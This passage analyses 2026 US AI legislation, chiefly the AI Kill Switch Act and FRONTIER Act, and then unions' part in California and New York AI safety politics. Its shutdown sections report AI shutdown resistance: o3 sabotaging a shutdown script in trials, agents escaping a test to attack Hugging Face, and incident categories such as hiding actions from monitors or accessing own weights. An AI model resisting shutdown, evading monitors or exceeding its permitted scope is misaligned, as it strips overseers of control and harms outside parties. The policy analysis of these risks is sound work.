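Lieu took up that question on July 23, 2026, when he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier, but most of the drafting came before that disclosure. The published draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is date-stamped July 13.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. California and New York instead count a company's revenue from everything it sells. A company that only publishes a model's weights for download would probably have no duties, and it could not switch off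 other people's copies.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

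Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, a far lower threshold than California's. They also include several events that need not hurt anybody, such as a model interfering with an order to shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitoring system, or getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

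Once such an incident had occurred, the homeland security secretary could order the company to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

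A company could owe up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its AI would lose about 15 days' revenue for each day it defied an order, while one that earned $50 billion a year would lose about 15 percent of one day's revenue. The largest companies might therefore take a court order more seriously than the fine. The bill lets the secretary refer a case to the attorney general to seek one.

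Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First Action, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moran made a more conservative case, saying that AI should keep advancing and describing control over it as a matter of stewardship.

### Whether a shutdown would work

The bill focuses much more on verifying that a company obeyed an order than on verifying beforehand that it could. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance by audit, inspection or forensic review. CISA could investigate and demand documents at other times, but the bill does not require a drill. The bill's voluntary standards for shutting down a system would also come up to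 90 days after the mandatory rules. Unless CISA added a testing requirement, a company might not fully test its switch until a real emergency.

The switch works best on a model that runs in its developer's own data centers. It can't reach stolen copies or copies that a model has sent elsewhere. A model might also resist being shut down. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. That result is a reason to put the switch in hardware or software that the model can't tamper with, and Lieu's bill leaves such details to CISA.

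The Hugging Face attack raises a different problem, which is that a switch is useful only if somebody notices in time that it is needed. OpenAI could presumably have cut off agents running in its own tests, but it did not stop them before they attacked another company.

The bill might not have applied to that attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and it covers systems that a company already offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and that they also used a GPT model customers could already buy. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI's lawyers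 would have had a good case. Lieu could fix this by covering internal models and ending the exception when a test affects outsiders.

In their 2026 Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen worry mainly that nobody has settled who should order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill would give the power to order one to a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire. CISA, which would do the technical work, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The grounds for using the emergency power are very broad. A model that concealed one minor action from a monitor could trigger it, though the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

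The second question matters to every business that uses these models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned of business continuity problems. For example, a hospital could lose its scheduling software through no fault of its own if the software relied on a suspended model. The bill directs CISA to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, which is sensible, but a backup helps only if the hospital arranged it before the suspension.

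Events in June had already shown that a shutdown could work and how blunt it could be. Roll Call reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. In a commentary on a different House bill, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that relying on powers not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix. This is a strong argument for some version of Lieu's bill, because the government has shown that it will act against a model without a purpose-built law, and such a law could at least give the company a hearing.

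### A select committee and the new majority

By September 2026, Solender reported, Lieu had also privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House. The House can vote to create one without approval from the Senate or the president. Recent select committees, such as the one on competition with China, have held hearings and written recommendations but could not send bills to the floor.

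Such a committee would help because no single committee now sees how the proposals fit together. House leaders sent Lieu's bill to the Homeland Security Committee and the main rival bill, introduced the same day, to Energy and Commerce and to Science. A select committee could question the same executives about all the proposals and keep a permanent expert staff. But the existing committees would keep their power over legislation, and their chairs may not welcome a competitor for witnesses and attention. The select committee could also become another task force, producing a good report that no one turns into law.

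Before the election, on September 13, Jeffries said on ABC that lawmakers had to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Days later, 107 House Democrats, about half of the caucus, asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026).

Jeffries, now the speaker-designate, made his firmest promise since winning the majority on November 23, when he pledged a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The pledge came after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigation among many planned inquiries. It concerns export controls and possible corruption more than model safety. The select committee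 was still only a possibility in early December.

Lieu will be in a better position to press for it. House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation on November 18, which makes him their fourth-ranking leader and the first Asian American in the post. He has said Congress could pass the kill switch bill before the new members arrive in January. That would require help from Johnson, who controls the floor until then and has said AI companies can police themselves.

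### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed House bill came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she agreed because of the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Their first draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, came out on June 4, 2026. It would have required audits twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

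The two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Scott Peters of San Diego, who had signed the letter against SB 1047.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three levels of duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pass an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by a new under secretary of commerce.

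The auditor would check only whether a company had kept its promises, while the verifier would judge whether its safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to compare faster drug research with a small chance of mass death, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. Companies would also choose their own verifiers, who might hesitate to lose a client. The bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

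A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| When the government can act | After a covered incident | When it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
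| Models used only inside a company | Probably not covered | Covered |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable on a new finding |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and criminal penalties if willful |
| Outside audits | Only to check compliance with an order | Every year for large developers |
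| State AI laws | No override | Bars state rules on the same subjects |

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the summer's events better than either Lieu's bill or California's SB 53. It counts loss of control and the theft of model weights as incidents even if no one is hurt. It also limits the government more, because the commerce secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, and no other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill, it would have to decide how much power Homeland Security would keep under that rule.

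The bill also has a gap that came up in the New York negotiations. A laboratory that spent enormous sums but had no products would stay in the lowest level, because the higher levels require revenue. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the government could exempt more companies on its own but would need Congress to cover more.

### The fight over state laws

The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's own summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. The July version would have preserved laws that apply to businesses in general, so California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on old consumer protection and nuisance statutes, could probably have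 continued.

This was a better trade for the states than most federal proposals. California, New York and Illinois would have lost their frontier safety laws, but the whole country would have gained audits and the power to stop a dangerous model, a power that Newsom and Hochul had both kept out of their states' laws. However, states would have depended on the commerce secretary to use that power, and could not have responded with stronger rules if the secretary refused.

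Trahan changed the bill's terms after the election. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to her November 19 summary, the bill would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override only weaker laws. A week later, she had not published the new text. The new majority gave her more leverage, but the change removes much of what had attracted Republicans. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office had promoted the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, whereas a federal minimum lets state rules differ as long as they are stricter than the minimum.

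Lieu has reached a similar position. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could replace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard," but by November 2026 he said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. He warns the industry that the alternative to federal rules is 50 sets of state rules, a warning that is more persuasive when companies believe Congress might free them from some of those rules.

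### Khanna's change of position

In 2024 Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, said he agreed that AI needed legislation but feared SB 1047 would be ineffective and hurt entrepreneurs and small businesses. Two years later he planned a much stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would outlaw self-improving AI until the federal government has safeguards in place, and it would create criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Wiener has pointed to the bill as a way to create a strong federal regulator.

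Khanna says he does not regret opposing SB 1047, and part of his record is consistent. The letter he signed asked for national rules, which his new bill would set. A ban on self-improving AI would not need to override SB 53, since a company could obey the ban and still publish the documents California requires.

But federalism explains only where he wants the rules made. SB 1047 would have let a company build any model if it took reasonable care, while his new bill would forbid a whole line of research. One objection in the 2024 letter was that the science of testing was immature, and researchers understand self-improving AI even less well. The simplest explanation is that Khanna now thinks the danger is much greater. He announced the plan within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and two months after the break-in. Politics may also have made the change easier. Khanna has a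 national following on the left, where distrust of AI companies had grown. A ban on self-improvement would also mainly affect a few rich laboratories, while he had feared that SB 1047 would hurt small businesses.

### Sanders's ban

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with Senate Democrats, went further on September 23. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The sponsors also want to pause advanced AI development temporarily.

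Khanna's conditional ban covers self-improvement, a method of building AI, while Sanders's permanent ban covers the result, superintelligence. A regulator can look for self-improvement as it happens by checking what a laboratory's models are working on. It is harder to know before training whether a model will be superintelligent, which is probably why Sanders's bill also needs the pause. The pause is the part of the bill most open to attack, because opponents can say that China would not pause.

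Sanders's position has more support among voters than in Congress. Frazier cites a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. The bill has little chance of becoming law while President Trump can veto it, but it makes audits and kill switches look moderate.

### Why the House passed no safety law

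As far as public records show, no bill by Lieu or Beyer that puts safety duties on frontier developers has become law. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes. That law addresses harm to identifiable victims and does not regulate how laboratories build models.

In 2023 Lieu thought Congress needed a commission before it could regulate well, which was reasonable at the time. The task force then did much of a commission's work, but Congress still passed no frontier safety law in the two years after its report, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Republicans controlled the House throughout the period, and even bills with support in committee stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Wiener and Bores belonged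 to the majority in their legislatures and could get a vote and then bargain with their governors, while Lieu and Beyer, in the minority, could usually get a Republican co-sponsor and hold a press conference but could not count on a vote.

The search for Republican partners also shaped what Lieu and Beyer proposed. Studies, commissions and limits on nuclear launches attracted Republicans early, but rules for AI companies became bipartisan only when Obernolte could offer his party preemption of state AI laws. Moran is an exception, since the kill switch bill does not override those laws. A conservative may find that bill easier to support than yearly audits, because a switch is easy to explain and a company mainly has to keep it ready until something goes wrong.

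Lieu and Beyer risked little with voters because their seats were safe. Lieu's colleagues promoted him without opposition four months after he introduced the kill switch bill. Trahan took a greater risk inside her party by accepting preemption when most Democrats opposed it, and Khanna proposed restricting an industry that employs many of his constituents. Moran supported a bill about runaway AI, and the U.S. president, a member of his own party, soon called its premise a hoax.

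Lieu's new job as a party leader will make AI legislation harder for him. He needed one willing Republican when he sponsored a bill, but now he has to help find a bill that both Peters, who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Casar, who wants to pause AI development, can vote for.

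## Labor unions and the sponsors of AI safety bills

Several unions supported the safety bills in California and New York, and Democrats writing a federal bill will want their help again. Most did little more than add their names. They worked much harder on other AI bills about automated management, layoffs and the copying of performers' voices and faces.

### Which unions backed which bills

SEIU California, which represents health care workers, janitors and public employees, supported SB 1047 early. It was the only union among the 39 supporters listed in the California State Assembly's June 2024 analysis. Most of the others were AI safety groups and small technology companies.

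SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, joined the bill's supporters after the legislature passed it. The union wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to sign the bill and called on its 160,000 members to support it, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). More than 120 actors and producers sent Newsom a similar letter, according to NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. Many of the signers belonged to SAG-AFTRA, The Verge Today reported.

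More unions supported SB 53 a year later, but SAG-AFTRA was not among the more than 50 supporters listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| Union | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | On the support list by June | On the support list |
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to Newsom and an appeal to members in September | Not on the list |
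| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not on the June list | On the support list; spoke briefly at a hearing |
| District Council of Iron Workers | Not on the June list | On the support list |

The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's umbrella group for unions, sent Ivan Fernandez to SB 53's Assembly hearing on July 16, 2025. He gave only his name, his organization and its position. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that the committee let only two supporters make an argument, so his brevity is weak evidence that the federation did not care. But Wiener could have brought a union witness, and instead he brought Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California.

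When SB 1047 cleared the legislature, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted no union official. A year later, he published praise for SB 53 from eight people, none of them from a union. This was probably sensible, because opponents were accusing him of driving away innovation, and a startup founder could answer that better than a union could.

In New York, labor groups backed the RAISE Act while Governor Hochul was trying to rewrite it, but there is little public evidence that any union campaigned for it as openly as SAG-AFTRA had for SB 1047.

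### Why unions would support a bill about catastrophe

Whistleblower protection seems the most natural reason for unions to support these bills, since protecting workers from retaliation is much of what unions do. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's supporting organizations said AI workers needed a special rule because existing law mostly protected reports of illegal conduct, and AI had few safety laws to violate. Many AI workers had also signed agreements that discouraged them from speaking.

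The timing counts against this as the main motive. In April 2025, SB 53 contained little except the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The committee listed 16 supporters, none of them unions. Unions were supporting the bill by September, after Wiener had added the safety plans and incident reports. They may have been busy in April, when nobody was opposing the bill and their support wasn't needed.

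The unions also stayed on the list after Wiener removed contractors from the protections, although they may not have had time to react to the late change. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener why he had made the last-minute amendments, he said he could not recall the details. His spokesperson later declined to name the people and organizations involved.

CalCompute offered unions a more concrete benefit. Under SB 53, the Assembly speaker appoints three representatives of affected workers' unions to the 14-member group that plans the cluster. The group must also recommend how the project can prioritize the state's current public employees, which would appeal to SEIU because it represents many of them. The benefit was still small, because the group's work depended on funding from the legislature, and a few seats on a planning body would not justify a large campaign.

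A common opponent is another plausible motive. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto, Government Technology reported. The song was likely to annoy a performers' union. The National Organization for Women, which wrote to Newsom alongside SAG-AFTRA, told The Verge that it saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. SAG-AFTRA, however, had less reason to see AI laboratories as its main opponent in 2024, because it had struck against film and television studios the year before.

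SAG-AFTRA's own explanation for supporting SB 1047 suggested that it hoped to set a precedent. In its letter, the union described members whose faces had appeared in fake pornography and whose likenesses had been stolen, then called the bill "a measured first step." The bill would not have addressed either problem, but a legislature that had made AI companies test for weapons risks might find it easier to regulate them again, and the union wanted more rules. It later backed AB 412, which would require developers to tell copyright owners about the use of their work in training, according to SAG-AFTRA.

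An exchange of support on other bills is the hardest motive to find evidence for. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA backed AB 2602, which requires a performer's informed consent before a company uses a digital replica. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) quotes the union's chief negotiator calling the bill "one of our top legislative priorities." The Senate passed it 37 to 1, so the union had little need to trade for votes there.

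SAG-AFTRA was still waiting for Newsom to sign AB 2602, a bill on digital replicas, when it wrote to him about SB 1047. A union that cared only about digital replicas would have had good reason to keep quiet about a bill he might veto. Newsom signed AB 2602 and a related bill on dead performers at the union's headquarters, according to SAG-AFTRA. He vetoed SB 1047 less than two weeks later.

### The bills unions wanted more

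The California federation's main AI bill of 2025 was SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 7* (2025) describes an early version, which would have required employers to give workers written notice of any automated system that affected them and limited how employers used such systems in decisions about jobs. The version that passed also barred employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline someone. For example, if a delivery company's software flagged a driver as too slow, a manager would have had to investigate before firing them.

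Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. He objected that its notice rules were unfocused and would cover harmless tools. He had already vetoed two bills requiring human operators in autonomous trucks.

The cost to businesses probably explains much of why Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed SB 7. SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of very large developers, most of which were already publishing safety plans, so he could sign it without angering most of the state's businesses. SB 7 would have applied to employers across the state, including many that had never lobbied on AI but would have noticed a new rule about their scheduling software.

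The New York State AFL-CIO, the state's federation of unions, has a similar agenda. One of its bills would regulate the AI tools employers use to hire, promote and evaluate people, and would require human oversight of those tools. Another, the New York Workforce Stabilization Act, would make employers with at least 100 workers report how their use of AI would affect jobs. It would also impose a 2 percent corporate income tax on companies that use AI to replace 15 or more employees.

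An insurer with 400 employees that replaced 20 of its call center staff with a chatbot would have to file the report and pay the tax. The RAISE Act would apply only to the developer of the chatbot's model, if that developer was large enough, and would not require it to consider the lost jobs.

New York unions have also won protections for public employees. In 2024 the New York State AFL-CIO celebrated the passage of the LOADinG Act, which regulates how state agencies use automated decision-making, and Hochul signed it that December. Government workers are easier for a legislature to protect because the state employs them and private companies have less reason to object.

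### Present harm and future catastrophe

Kate Brennan complained that the RAISE Act left out the surveillance and injury of workers, and many unions could say the same about every bill in this group. Wiener told the July 2025 hearing that other bills dealt with present harms, much the same answer Bores had given Brennan.

They were right that a legislature can pass both kinds of law, but that doesn't mean it will. SB 53 was the first bill heard at that hearing, after the chair announced that Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas had withdrawn SB 238, a bill on workplace surveillance tools, from the day's agenda.

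Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 7 even if he had not signed SB 53. He vetoed the first truck bill in 2023, before any frontier safety bill had reached him, and the second in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. These vetoes weaken another argument critics can make, that safety bills make it easier for a governor to refuse unions. The timing of SB 7 does fit that argument, because Newsom could describe himself as a leader on AI after signing SB 53 and then veto SB 7 with less political damage.

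Both sponsors had some record on workers' issues outside AI safety. Bores wrote the law that stops employers from claiming inventions their workers make on their own time. As a San Francisco supervisor, Wiener wrote a 2016 ordinance that gave many private employees six weeks of fully paid parental leave. His congressional platform included larger unemployment benefits and taxes on companies that profit from AI. None of these laws and proposals included the limits on automated management that unions were asking for.

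Construction unions have an additional interest, because building a data center takes large numbers of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 limited how many data centers a company could build, so the Iron Workers could support SB 53 without threatening their members' work.

Wiener's newer proposals are riskier for those members. A cap on the computing power companies can use to develop AI could reduce demand for new buildings, and a moratorium on data centers, which Micah Lasher supported in Manhattan, would stop much of the work. A nurses' union might welcome a moratorium if it kept electricity bills down. Democrats who move from disclosure rules to limits on growth will find it harder to keep the support of both kinds of union.

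### Wiener and the building trades

Wiener's longest argument with organized labor was about housing. In 2017 he wrote SB 35, which speeds up approval of new housing in cities that have fallen behind on their targets. To win union support, he required developers of many larger projects to pay prevailing wages and use a "skilled and trained workforce." This means a set share of the workers in most trades must have graduated from approved apprenticeships, many of which unions help run.

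The rule guaranteed work for union members, but developers complained that there were too few qualified workers, especially outside the big cities. The carpenters' union came to agree. It thought it could organize more workers if developers built more housing under simpler wage rules.

Wiener's SB 423 extended SB 35 in 2023. It dropped the workforce rule for most buildings but kept the prevailing wage requirement. The carpenters supported him, but the State Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents most of the other construction unions, fought the change. The final law kept the stricter rule for buildings taller than 85 feet. In 2025 the council also opposed SB 79, his bill to allow taller buildings near transit, until he added labor standards for some projects.

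These fights did not stop the Iron Workers from supporting SB 53. Their effect on Wiener's race for Congress is less clear. The San Francisco Building and Construction Trades Council endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, and its leader, Rudy Gonzalez, managed her campaign. Mission Local (2026) described this as surprising, because the council was known for supporting new construction and Wiener had spent years trying to increase it. The old dispute may have made the council less grateful for his housing bills. But the San Francisco council is separate from the state council, and Chan had her own close ties to unions.

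### Endorsements in San Francisco and Manhattan

Most unions that took a side in the two congressional races opposed Wiener and supported Bores.

| Type of union | San Francisco | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| State federation | Chan | Lasher, on its list for the general election |
| Teachers | Chan: California Teachers Association and AFT 2121 | Bores: United Federation of Teachers and NYSUT |
| Public employees | Chan: SEIU California, which had first endorsed both her and Wiener | Bores: District Council 37 |
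| Others | Chan: National Nurses United, the city's firefighters and the building trades council | Bores: Communications Workers of America District 1 and United Auto Workers Region 9A |

SEIU California's decision is the most revealing because the union put a disagreement about taxing companies ahead of two years of agreement with Wiener on AI safety. It had supported both of his safety bills and at first endorsed him jointly with Chan. It withdrew its endorsement after he opposed Proposition D, a San Francisco ballot measure known as the CEO tax, according to Paulson (2026), a former head of the San Francisco Labor Council. OccupySF's *SEIU California un-endorses Scott Wiener for Congress* (2026) notes that the union would otherwise have had to split any spending evenly between the two candidates.

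Any rival would have struggled to beat Chan among unions. Mission Local reported that she had pushed several times to raise the minimum wage and that her website displayed the seals of 35 unions. Martha Hawthorne, a member of the SEIU local's political committee, praised Chan's record on union rights, housing, tenants, public services and taxing billionaires. Hawthorne did not mention AI, which Chan also wanted to regulate. Working Families Party's *California WFP Endorses Connie Chan for Congress* (2026) shows that nurses, firefighters, building trades and college teachers announced their support for Chan in the same week in February.

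Some unions stayed with Wiener, according to 48 Hills. Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers and one of the country's best-known labor leaders, also endorsed him. Casey, a Chan ally, told Mission Local (2026) that, to his knowledge, Huerta had never endorsed a candidate whom both the state and city labor movements had rejected. Gonzalez said he would send her a list of all the unions supporting Chan, "Just to let her know."

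Labor could not match the money on Wiener's side. Mission Local described union spending for Chan as possibly "a day late and a dollar short." KQED's *Saikat Chakrabarti Launches Campaign to Support Connie Chan’s Bid for Congress* (2026) reports that Chakrabarti, who had lost to her in the primary, promised to help pay for a committee backing her. Chan still lost, so Wiener will enter Congress owing very little to most of the labor movement.

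Bores had a much easier time winning union support. He grew up hearing how Disney had locked out his father, studied labor relations at Cornell and joined picket lines as an assemblyman. City & State (2026) reported in March that District Council 37, the city's largest public sector union, was backing him. In May, City & State (2026) wrote that he had a "monopoly" on educators' support across the state. CWA District 1 also endorsed him.

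Some of Bores's union supporters talked about AI, unlike Chan's. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the United Federation of Teachers, said Bores had "demanded tighter regulations on AI" and that technology billionaires were trying to silence him. In UAW Region 9A's *NYC CAP Announces Fourth Round of 2026 Endorsements* (2026), the auto workers' regional director, Brandon Mancilla, first mentioned the picket lines, then predicted that Bores would lead on AI and Medicare for All. The region also represents many university employees and other professionals, who have their own reasons to worry about AI.

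Leading the Future's attacks probably made Bores's record more useful to these unions. The super PAC's donors were rich investors, so a union leader could defend an AI law as part of a familiar fight against wealthy employers, without having to explain biological weapons or runaway models. Wiener could have made the same argument, but technology executives were helping to fund his race, and he had just opposed a tax that unions wanted.

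Union support did not win Bores his primary either, which he lost by about 4,300 votes. NYSUT (2026), the statewide teachers' union, offers its candidates phone calls, door knocking and donations, all of which matter in a race with that margin. The New York State AFL-CIO (2026) lists Lasher as its candidate in the district, but the list gives dates only for the general election. It probably reflects his win in June and is poor evidence that the federation preferred him to Bores in the primary.

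### The AFL-CIO and federal preemption

The national AFL-CIO, to which most large American unions belong, opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. That October it published AI principles that are mostly about work. It wants stronger collective bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI by employers, protection for creative work, and a say for workers in how companies develop and introduce the technology. Little of this resembles SB 1047, but the federation and the sponsors of safety bills both want states to remain free to regulate AI.

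The interests of unions and the sponsors of AI safety bills could diverge over how much state law a federal law overrides. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but a state could probably still have passed a bill like SB 7, because limits on firing people by algorithm are a different subject. A broad override of state AI laws would threaten both kinds of law.

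Unions therefore have less to lose from a narrow override than Wiener and Bores do. If Republicans offered a federal law requiring notice of AI layoffs in exchange for replacing the states' safety laws, the AFL-CIO would have to decide how much it was willing to give up for its allies. The sponsors would have to make the same decision about the unions if a strong safety bill came with a ban on state rules about automated management.
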